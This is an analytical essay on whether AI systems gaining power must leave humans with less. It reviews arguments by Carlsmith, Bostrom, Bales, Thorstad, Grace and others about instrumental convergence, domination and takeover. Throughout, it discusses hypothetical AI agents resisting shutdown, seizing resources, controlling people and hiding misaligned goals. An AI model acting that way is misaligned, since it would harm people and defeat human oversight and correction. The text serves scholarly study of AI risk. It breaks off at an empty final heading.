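# Whether AI Can Gain Power Without Taking It from People

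## The argument in dispute and the terms it uses

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, power-seeking is the tendency of an agent with goals to gather and hold on to whatever helps it reach them. One of the main arguments for catastrophic risk from AI begins with that tendency. Money, energy, information and the freedom to keep working help with almost any goal, so an AI agent that plans well will have reason to get them, whatever its goal happens to be. If the agent is also far more capable than people, it will probably succeed, and people will be left with less. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophe, call this one the Problem of Power-Seeking. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

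1. People will build highly capable AI agents that have goals.
2. Power is useful for most goals.
3. So those agents will seek power.
4. So humans will lose power.

The last step is in dispute here. Someone can accept that AI agents will want power, and even that they will get a great deal of it, and still ask why anyone else should end up with less. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most of the discussion has focused on showing that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, and rather little on showing that people would then lose theirs. Bales also separates three meanings of "losing power": other parties might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), people might become unable to build good lives (incapacitation), or they might no longer have a say in the course of civilisation (disenfranchisement). All three count as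 disempowerment, but one can happen without the others.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known full version of the argument. It has six premises about the period up to 2070. (1) It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, that understand how power would help their plans, and that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. (2) There will be strong incentives to build them. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. (5) This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. (6) That outcome will be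 an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The argument moves from AI gaining power to people losing it between the fourth and fifth premises.

### Goals, means and convergence

In this literature, an agent has a goal, roughly, if it chooses actions because its model of the world predicts that they will lead to a certain result. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner in this sense, but not a thermostat. The argument applies only to agents that can also represent facts such as that more computing power would help them achieve their goals. AlphaGo cannot represent such facts because its model covers only the Go board.

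An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve the final ones. A woman saving up to visit her sister wants the visit for its own sake and the money to pay for it. Her neighbour may be saving for a boat. The two share no final goal, but a stranger who knew nothing about either of them could safely predict that both would like more money. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that some instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals.

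The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) applied the idea to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*. He used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and derived several of them for any sufficiently advanced system that pursues goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. It will try to improve itself because better algorithms would improve every future game, and it will protect its goals because changing them would spoil those games. It will also seek space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because more of these helps with almost any goal.

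Omohundro adds here that such a system has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting resources. The fourth step therefore entered the argument early, but with little support. Indifference removes one obstacle to harming people, but it does not establish that harming them is the easiest way to get matter and energy. A chess robot indifferent to its neighbours might still find it easier to buy electricity than to steal it.

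Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named instrumental convergence and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly all their other goals.

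Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent agent could therefore care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Such an agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded the most decimals, but would turn against humanity once it expected destroying humanity to yield more. How often an agent would expect this is an open question. Bostrom's strongest claims about resources concern an agent with no serious rivals, which is an unusual case. For agents competing with others of similar strength, Bostrom allows that investing in expansion may not be worthwhile, and that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that are not yet well understood.

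### From a list of drives to one word

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that Omohundro and Bostrom made little use of the word "power", and that later writers grouped most of the items on the lists under that heading. The grouping is understandable, because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources, information and intelligence all add to what an agent can achieve. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, had already come close to this usage, describing the basic drives as things that tend to increase an agent's "general influence and freedom of action".

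In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power as, roughly, whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", relative to the surroundings they act in. Under this definition, Bostrom's five goals become five ways of having more power. Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power in this sense as the number of options open to an agent, because an agent with more options is more likely to be able to reach a result it prefers. Carlsmith remarks that the term "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking" does.

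Carlsmith acknowledges that this definition makes the second step of the argument nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on its other steps. The definition also covers quite different things. A system that finds a faster algorithm has gained power by this standard, and so has a system that takes over a factory, but only the second has taken anything from anyone. In ordinary speech, "power" suggests people who can make others obey, such as presidents and generals, but the definition doesn't mention obedience.

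Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how much effort it takes to get. Carlsmith notes that most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, because the return wouldn't justify the effort for them, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. So if an agent with few opportunities to gain power doesn't seek it, that is weak evidence about what the agent would do with many.

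### Fixed sums, broad goals and overwhelming leads

A situation is zero-sum, or constant-sum, when gains and losses add up to a fixed total, so that one party can gain only what another loses. In a poker game among friends, for example, one player's winnings are the other players' losses. An exchange is positive-sum when it can leave every party better off. A baker sells a loaf to a customer because the baker would rather have the money and the customer would rather have the bread. Many dealings have elements of both. The baker and the customer both benefit from the sale, but any increase in the price benefits the baker at the customer's expense.

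It is hard to say whether power is zero-sum. Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" because adding up gains and losses requires a common measure, and what one party gains may not be what the other loses. There is no agreed unit for comparing a company's computing power with a citizen's influence on an election. The clearest zero-sum cases are positional goods, whose value depends on one's share relative to others. Doubling everyone's votes, for example, would give nobody more influence.

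How much an agent wants depends on the scope of its goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a goal "broadly-scoped" if it reaches far into the future, covers much of the world or many kinds of task, or still applies in entirely new circumstances. The goals that matter most here are those that more resources always help to achieve. A robot sent to fetch one cup of coffee has a reason to stay operational only until it delivers the cup, but one told to ensure that nobody in the city ever goes without coffee has a reason to do so indefinitely, and to secure the supply of beans. Bales draws the same contrast with a stock-trading system, whose goal might be to advise on a single trade within the next minute or to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how.

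However, an agent with a narrow goal may still seek many resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count for ever smaller gains in certainty. It would have reason to stop only if using more resources had some drawback for it, or if it were willing to accept that the count was probably right.

Finally, an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that it could impose its will on everyone else. An adult in charge of a room of toddlers has this advantage, because the adult can decide who gets each toy even if all the toddlers band together. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the setting. A technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not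 be sufficient today, and domination may be much harder than destruction. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could take what it wanted instead of buying it, and much of the dispute is about whether any AI would have such an advantage.

### The two positions

Critics of the last step argue that means are useful for most goals, but that an agent can get them by producing and trading things, which need not leave anyone worse off. Force invites retaliation and ends future trade. They conclude that most goals are better served by acquiring means in ways that also benefit others. An agent would do better by ruining people only in special circumstances, and the critics want those circumstances described and shown to be likely. Bales does not go this far, but gives an example of gain without loss. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer may become rich and the patients healthy, so that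 all of them can do more than before.

Defenders answer that the special circumstance is ordinary once the gains are large. Matter and energy are finite, and an agent that always has a use for more will eventually want the resources people live on. Conflicts can also be over outcomes. Two parties with incompatible plans for the same valley cannot both get their way, however rich they are. Ngo and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with human preferences) to gain power "at the expense of humanity's own power", for two reasons. First, many types of power, including military power, are zero-sum. Second, people would use their power to disable or correct such systems, which gives the systems a reason to take it from them. The second reason could hold even if nothing were scarce, as long as people could still disable or correct the systems.

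The disagreement is partly about how much power agents will seek. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that certain things are useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and evidence for the first two does not establish it. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank even if it were safe, and thinks few people find world domination appealing. Yet Tarsney finds that power-seeking is *more* predictable in agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. When less power is within reach, an observer often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. If Tarsney is right, power-seeking is easiest to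 predict in the agents whose success would leave the least power for anyone else.

How an agent gets its power matters too. In Bales's examples, someone who invents a new mining technique may add to the stock of metal available to all, while a thief adds nothing. A buyer who honestly acquires the last easily reached ore, leaving others to dig deeper, falls between the two. The use of power matters as well, since a country that pays a fair price for its steel will still alarm its neighbours if it builds tanks with it. Tarsney lists three reasons to expect catastrophe from a superhuman agent that values power. Its success might itself disempower humanity; its final goal might be ruinous, such as turning the solar system into paperclips; or its best route to power might involve killing or enslaving people. Only the first depends on whether one party gains power at another's expense, so showing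 that most power is positive-sum would not answer the other two.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the last step. Conceptual analysis can test whether "power" keeps one meaning throughout the argument, and which kind of power most goals favour. Theorems describe what ideal agents would do alone, and both theorems and simulations describe what they would do among others. Models of conflict identify when an agent gains more by force than by trade. Physical quantities measure how much there is to compete for. Economic models show what happens to people who trade with far more productive partners, and whether growing wealth makes up for a shrinking say in shared decisions. History provides many cases of contact between unequal human groups, and experiments with language-model agents provide direct observations of AI systems.

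## Two senses of power and the charge of equivocation

The simplest argument that people lose power when AI systems gain it is that whatever power one party gains, another must lose. Political theorists were debating this claim long before anyone applied it to AI. The political scientist James Read reviews their arguments in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011). He calls power variable-sum if everyone's power can grow or shrink together, even if one party sometimes gains at another's expense.

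### The dispute in political theory

Thomas Hobbes expressed the zero-sum view in the seventeenth century, long before it had that name. He wrote that one man's power is simply its excess over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Yet the definition of power in his *Leviathan* (1651), a man's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", does not mention rivals. As Read points out, this definition covers persuasion and voluntary exchange as well as violence. Conflict enters only when Hobbes describes people seeking good things in a world of scarcity, with little trust or enforceable law. In the argument about AI, Carlsmith's definition of power as whatever helps many agents pursue many objectives doesn't mention rivals either, so anyone who infers that people will lose out has to add a premise about the circumstances.

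In 1956 the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* that real power in American society was concentrating in a small, privileged and irresponsible class. A year later the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This definition does not require B to lose anything. A good teacher, for example, gets pupils to do many things they would not otherwise do. According to Read, the definition became zero-sum only when researchers tried to apply it. To determine what people would otherwise have done, they assumed that people would have followed their own preferences or interests. So they looked for power in open conflicts, where one side won and the other lost.

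Talcott Parsons, another sociologist, objected that Mills had treated power only as a way for one group to get what it wants by stopping another from doing so. Parsons thought that power resembles wealth, which people have to produce before they can divide it. He used "power" to mean a society's capacity to mobilise its resources for goals to which the public has committed itself. In 1963 he compared governments to banks. Depositors who trust a bank allow it to lend out their savings, and the loans make the economy grow. Citizens who trust a government accept new obligations, which allow it to do things that nobody could do before. His example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Power can also shrink, as Parsons thought it had in the 1950s, when Senator McCarthy's accusations destroyed trust in government. Parsons could therefore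 treat the zero-sum case as a special one, in which the total amount of power is fixed and one party can gain only what another loses.

Read considers this the most fully developed case against the zero-sum view, but he thinks it has a serious gap. Parsons explains how a whole society's power can grow, but not how that growth reaches its members. Read compares him to an economist who can track national income but not the income of the median household. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the rise of the first states, around 3000 BC, as an enormous creation of new power, and speculated that most of the people involved were worse off as a result. Mills and Parsons could also both be right, because an elite can tighten its hold on a society whose total power is growing. Similarly, if AI greatly increases what civilisation can do, it is still an open question how much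 of that increase people will control.

Some writers have tried to settle the question by definition. Peter Morriss treats power purely as ability, or power-to, and concludes that power itself is never zero-sum. Read objects that this avoids the question, which is how one party's power over others affects what those others can do. In 1974, Steven Lukes instead defined the exercise of power as affecting people contrary to their interests. That made all power harmful, including the power that oppressed people would need to free themselves. In 2005, Lukes called the harmful kind domination and treated it as one kind of power among others.

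Read himself argues that gains and losses of power depend on the relationship. He finds a promising example in Mark Haugaard's account of elections. The losing party in a democracy accepts defeat because the rules protect its chance of winning next time, so both sides keep their capacity to act. If the same side always loses, this benefit is in doubt. Read also distinguishes inequality from loss, since one party can be much stronger than another without being strong *because* the other is weak. He cites Keith Dowding, who notes that a group can be powerless without anyone else stopping it.

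### Bales's charge

Bales, in a paper first released in April 2024, brings these distinctions to the argument about AI. He grants a good deal at the outset: AI systems will seek power, they will get a lot of it, and their goals will include no concern for human flourishing. (His own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably.) He then considers a simple argument for the conclusion that people will lose power:

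1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others will lose power, and those others will plausibly include humans.

The first premise, that power always has a loser, is true of domination, which for Bales means illegitimate power over someone, because domination requires someone to dominate. It is false of power-to, as his example of the researcher who cures cancer shows. But the usual support for the second premise, that AI systems will gain power, is instrumental convergence, which is a claim about power-to. If power-over always has a loser and AI systems will gain power-to, it doesn't follow that people will lose power. The argument looks valid only because it equivocates, using the word "power" in a different sense in each premise.

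Bales says power has a "dual nature" if someone always loses power when someone else gains it. He prefers this term to "zero-sum" because it makes a weaker claim, which doesn't require measuring gains and losses on the same scale. If a blackmailer forces a clerk to copy a secret file, the clerk loses power to the blackmailer, although what the clerk loses (some independence) is not what the blackmailer gains. The weaker claim is also more useful to argue against, because refuting it refutes the stronger one. If power-to can grow without anyone losing power, it has no dual nature, so it can't be zero-sum either.

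Bales sometimes attributes a dual nature to power-over in general, but an example he borrows from the philosopher Allen shows that only some power-over has it. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach does it to improve their skills and further their careers. The coach has power over the players in Dahl's sense, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. So an AI system that gained power over people would disempower them only if that power were also illegitimate. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests.

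Bales's other two forms of disempowerment are incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of one kind of power-to, the capacity to build a good life. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, to the extent that no human process, not even a dictatorship, shapes civilisation. A human dictator who used AI to seize the world would therefore dominate almost everyone without disenfranchising humanity.

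### Control over people as a means

Bales then looks for arguments that reach the same conclusion without changing the meaning of "power". The first is that an AI system that wants power-to may seek power-over to get it or keep it, even if the system has no interest in ruling anyone. People can do useful work, so directing them helps the system get things done. People are also a threat, because if they are free to act, they might shut the system down or build a rival to it.

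Whether this control would amount to domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales finds two tests in Allen's work. Under the stricter test, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit that person. An AI system pursuing its own ends would fail this test however well it treated people. Under the looser test, power is not domination if the person in fact benefits, so a system that hired people on good terms might pass. Bales favours the stricter test, but adds that the harm of being dominated has to be weighed against any benefits. Under the looser test, the argument also needs the claim that AI systems will control people in ways that leave them worse off.

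A system could control people without incapacitating them. It could obtain human labour by paying wages, and it could protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies out of people's hands, as governments already do. People could live good lives under both arrangements. But a system with a broadly scoped goal has a reason to get as much work out of people as it can and to suppress even minor human interference, because any interference makes its goal harder to achieve.

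Disenfranchisement depends on the scope of a system's goals in much the same way. A system with a limited task has little use for control over the course of civilisation, whereas one with a vast goal would want civilisation's resources devoted to that goal. Bales allows for exceptions. If taking over were easy enough, a coalition of systems with modest goals might sign a binding contract to seize control together and use it to serve every member's goal, though the coalition would need a great deal of power and very good coordination. Many systems with narrow goals might also collectively disenfranchise people without any of them intending it, but Bales leaves the effects of many systems interacting for separate study.

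The argument also assumes that AI systems would be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that they had nothing to gain or fear from people. It is most straightforward if force would serve AI systems better than trade.

### Taking and using resources

The second repaired argument does not require AI systems to control anyone. One party's gain in power-to does not generally entail another's loss, but some ways of gaining it can leave others with less, as theft does and as honest buying can when easily obtained supplies are limited.

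How an agent uses its means can matter as much as how it got them. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who plant trees or poison forests change the conditions others have to live in, including people born generations later. Nobody has to give or obey an order for this to happen. Similarly, an AI system could remake the physical world for its own purposes and leave it less habitable for people.

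How much people would lose also depends mostly on the scope of the systems' goals. A few systems with modest goals would need modest resources and leave plenty for everyone else, but a great many might not. Bales compares them to locusts, which strip a field although each one eats little. A system with an unbounded goal and the ability to take nearly everything would have reason to take what people need to live. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the extreme version in 2008, when he wrote that an AI with no feelings about people either way could still have another use for the atoms in their bodies. Bales thinks it is far from established that AI systems will have unbounded goals, and he notes that Yudkowsky's claim also depends on other disputable assumptions.

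This second argument is in one way more robust than the first. The first depends on people being useful or dangerous to AI systems, so it loses its force if the systems become so capable that people are neither. But a system with a use for the land under a city has the same reason to take it whether or not the inhabitants could help or hinder the system.

The same process could disenfranchise people. It might leave them too little to build a civilisation worth having, or they might keep Earth while AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy. The system could also use its resources to gain control over people, which leads back to the first argument.

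### Power that nobody uses

Both repaired arguments are about what AI systems would do with their power. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would lose something important even if the systems never did anything to them. His argument draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose best-known contemporary defender is Philip Pettit. For Pettit, a free person has no master, not even a kind one. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) illustrates this with a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because it can wander only as long as the rider allows it. On this view, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it has no reliable way to control it.

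A friendly superintelligence would have this capacity simply because it would be so much more capable than people. Sparrow therefore concludes that we should not want even a friendly one to exist. He doesn't think it would help if the superintelligence asked people what they want before acting. Citizens can be free under a government partly because they could overthrow it as a last resort, but he doubts that people could ever overthrow a superintelligence.

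Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by testing an imagined superintelligent authority against six conditions that we might expect a governing institution to meet, such as accountability and the possibility of correction. The authority fails four of them. Rost thinks that better institutional design might address two of the failures, but not domination. Even a perfectly benevolent authority dominates people who cannot effectively contest what it does, and no design will enable them to do so if the gap in ability is permanent. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising already threaten freedom in the republican sense.

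If Sparrow is right, something close to the short argument works. An agent with enough power-to is *able* to make people do things, whether or not it tries. We could then get from one sense of power to the other just by showing that AI had become much stronger than any check people could place on it. We would not need to claim anything about the agent's goals, or that force would gain it more than trade. Even the outcome that critics of the last step hope for might count as disempowerment. AI systems might have earned everything they own through honest trade, and people might be richer than ever, but the systems would still dominate people if they could take whatever they liked.

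Given his assumptions, Bales thinks this potential domination is likely but not certain, because some AI systems might build institutions that prevent others from controlling people or ensure that any such control is legitimate. He focuses on domination that AI systems actually exercise because he thinks that question is less settled. He also acknowledges that some people will deny that unused power disempowers anyone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, the horse loses no freedom until the rider pulls on the reins.

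Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this would have to be bad. Luck argues that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally well to God, who could also interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts all of Sparrow's premises should therefore want neither God nor a benevolent alien civilisation with sufficiently advanced technology to exist. Luck finds this hard to accept and so rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. Suppose that people, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every civilisation that might one day rival theirs. An AI system that could never act against human interests would have to let them, but one that was able to do so might stop them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although people are less free in it.

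This is a good reason to doubt that domination is always bad overall, but it doesn't show that domination takes nothing away. In Luck's second future, people have lost the power to decide what their civilisation does, and Luck argues that they deserved to lose it. Luck is also not confident that a real superintelligence would interfere only when it was right to. Sparrow's view may therefore still be right as a claim about disempowerment, but it is much less useful as a step in Carlsmith's argument, whose conclusion concerns the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People who lived well for millions of years alongside an AI system that could overpower them, but never did, would be dominated in Sparrow's sense, but it would take a further argument to show that this was a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

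### How much the charge establishes

Bales's charge defeats the short argument, but few of the leading writers rely on that argument alone. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, point to military power and to people's ability to switch AI systems off. Carlsmith restated his argument in 2025, and in Thorstad's version of it, one premise is that some misaligned systems will "seek power over humans in high-impact ways". This premise makes the move from one sense of power to the other explicit. It may be false, but it is a claim about what AI systems will do, so we can ask for evidence.

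Thorstad does find a jump of this kind in a well-known theorem about power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could seek power in that sense because it wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales. Yet they then conjecture that ideal agents will tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, and Thorstad finds little argument for that step.

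The distinction between the two senses is also less clear than the charge suggests. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about outcomes, which makes it a form of power-to, and imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They are so deferential that if any one of them asked for different toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it too. Now suppose that they want different toppings and none of them will give way. One of them can have the power to get the pizza they want only if the others lack the power to prevent it. One friend's gain in power-to is then a loss for the others, even though no one is giving orders. The cancer cure could leave everyone better off partly because nobody was trying to keep the patients ill. So when an AI system gains power-to, we also need to know what it can now do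 and whether people want something incompatible with that.

Bales ends with a list of ten claims that bear on whether AI's gain would be humanity's loss. Four are about goals, including that some systems will have broadly scoped goals and that people will lack the control needed to make those goals safe. Three are about ability, namely that AI systems will be more capable than people, that they will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. He does not think all ten must be true for people to be radically disempowered, or that their truth would guarantee it. He finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are correct, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

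The other three claims are about circumstances. The first is that AI systems will pass through a stage at which they can control people and still have reason to. The second is that force will serve them better than cooperation. The third is that they will gain power-to in settings where this reduces other people's power-to. Someone could accept everything on the list about goals and ability, and so expect AI systems to become extremely powerful, while rejecting all three.

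## Which kind of power most goals make useful

Critics of the last step point out that "power" has two senses. They also claim that most goals make only modest power useful, and that an agent can usually get it without taking it from anyone. If they are right, someone who knows nothing about an AI system's goals can predict that it will want to keep running and have some money, but not that it will want to rule.

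### Control, robustness and usefulness for many goals

The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three kinds of power in *Robustness and Resource Control*. Resource control power is control over things that matter to people, such as iron or oxygen, or over what other agents do. A mine on a distant moon wouldn't count unless people's fate depended on it. An agent has goal robust power if it is well placed to reach its goal even when things go wrong. A traveller who can afford a taxi has more of this power than one who has only a bus ticket. An agent has goal agnostic power if someone who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to get what it wants. Carlsmith's definition of power is close to this third kind.

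Levinstein and Rushing think that almost any capable agent with a distant goal will seek goal robust power, because it can't foresee everything and needs a plan that works despite surprises. But what makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. A mathematician who cares most about proving theorems needs to stay alive and pay the rent. She would accept a fortune if it took no effort, but she might refuse to spend decades earning one, because that would take time away from mathematics. The US president has far more power than she does, but holding that office would hinder anyone who wanted privacy or a career in professional baseball. So staying alive helps with nearly every goal and money helps with most, but high office helps with only some.

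Levinstein and Rushing consider an AI with the extreme goal of calculating the digits of pi. They argue that seizing the world's chip factories and turning all reachable matter into computers, as the usual account predicts, may be the fastest plan without being the safest, since a rival superintelligence or a cosmic accident could ruin it. The AI might prefer to scatter hardy engineered microbes through the galaxy to do the calculation. If it needed chips, it might care less about owning the factories than about having a healthy economy that kept making and improving chips. They conclude that an AI will seek control over resources only if its particular goal makes such control part of a robust plan.

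Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system will seek power in some way that endangers humanity's survival or future. This personal estimate covers what such a system would try to do, not whether it would succeed. It can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5% or 10%, which also cover whether people build such systems by 2070 and whether the systems succeed. Levinstein and Rushing also concede that taking over could be among the best plans for an AI that saw people as a threat to its survival, or that needed large amounts of a material people need too.

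The first of these exceptions may be quite broad. One of their illustrations of robustness is chess, where a player who controls the center has good replies to most moves. But the player gets those replies partly by leaving the opponent with fewer good moves. More generally, an agent can make its plans more robust by weakening others who might obstruct them. This is why Tarsney thinks an agent's best route to power might involve killing or enslaving people. The pi-calculating AI would have such a motive if it feared rival superintelligences, since people could build one.

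But attacking people would also be dangerous for the AI, and if it relied on a human economy for its chips, it would be attacking its own supplier. This reason for restraint lasts only as long as the AI needs the supplier. Levinstein and Rushing therefore show that seeking robustness doesn't always mean seeking control, but they don't show that seeking robustness tends to lead away from control.

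### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each going further than the one before. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things are useful for many goals, *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents will pursue those things, and *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Goal Realization is about individual goals, but agents usually have several. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even though the money would help with many of his goals, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for Goal Pursuit must therefore show that an agent's other goals won't outweigh its reasons for getting the useful thing. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how much of that thing agents would seek, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments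 nor the theorems about power-seeking establish this claim.

Defenders usually support it by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad answers that most misalignment wouldn't be enough. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting", or value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweighed the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

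Thorstad doubts that training will produce either. He accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, as when a game-playing program that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys for their own sake. But he points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand moral considerations much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

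This exchange is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about which goals would guide a more capable system's actions. Thorstad himself notes that a system with misaligned goals might have reason to hide them.

### Trade and law as the usual means

Even an agent that would benefit from ruling the world has to weigh that benefit against the difficulty of taking over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes her own wish for romance as an example. Controlling the universe would help a little, but gaining control would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is absurd. Whether taking over is the best way to achieve a goal therefore depends on how much it would help and how hard it would be, and for human goals it almost never is. Grace agrees that an AI would probably find taking over easier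 than she would, but doubts that it would be so much easier that an absurd plan became the obvious one. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while more or less obeying the law. People might end up buying far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone would never be the best way to sell more.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, objected in a June 2024 comment that *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a guide for donors, "overlooks lawful, non-predatory strategies for satisfying goals". Most people don't steal to get food and housing, because trade, compromise and the courts usually work better. Barnett argued that anyone who expects AI systems to behave differently has to explain why.

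In comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), Barnett argued that war is wasteful and that other AI systems would resist a takeover if it threatened their own goals. Someone might also discover the plot early, and an AI that failed could be shut down. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and use the money to buy an enormous number of paperclips. Barnett also doubted that AI systems would unite against people. He thought future wars of conquest were more likely to be fought between coalitions that each included both humans and AIs.

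Grace adds that an AI might benefit from taking part in society, because much of what people can do depends on their society's stock of knowledge and tools, and rather little on how clever they are. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would therefore probably gain more by selling its work than by trying to build up a private stock of technology. Grace notes, however, that people might not pay AI systems or let them own property, in which case the proceeds would go to the systems' owners. This would keep the systems weaker, but it would also prevent them from gaining power lawfully through trade.

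Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Barnett that "lawful and peaceful" doesn't mean voluntary. AI systems might spread an ideology so compelling that people agreed to starve in order to feed a growing robot economy. Or they might bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and then fill the ocean floor with factories until the seas boiled. Barnett considered the second case both violent and unlawful, and thought it very hard to tell propaganda from honest persuasion in speculative scenarios like the first. He had already conceded that his argument didn't address people peacefully and voluntarily handing over control. His claim is about how AI systems would gain power and doesn't address how much they would end up with.

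### Why people hold back

The comparison with people matters only if what restrains people would also restrain AI systems, and the critics disagree about what restrains people. Thorstad imagines a robbery he could get away with and says his values would stop him. Barnett thinks shared values explain little. If people had the same goals, he argues, they would hardly need criminal law. He sees the legal system as a compromise that lets agents with conflicting goals pursue them efficiently without hurting one another.

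Defenders can accept that either values or the threat of punishment restrains people, because an AI that lacks those values, or is too strong to punish, might not be restrained. In the 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith thinks both matter, since societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong. Carlsmith also thinks nobody is good enough to be trusted with unlimited power. Grace observes that even particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, but she expects incentives to work on a narrower range of values as agents become more capable.

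Barnett answers that the law would become more capable as well. He imagines genetically engineered people, each generation smarter than the last, who gradually take on roles in the legal system and help it police increasingly sophisticated behaviour. AI systems could do the same. This would give AI systems a reason to obey laws that other AI systems were willing to enforce. It would protect people only if those laws still covered them, so it matters whether the enforcers would gain anything by upholding the rights of much weaker parties.

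### Goals that always gain from more

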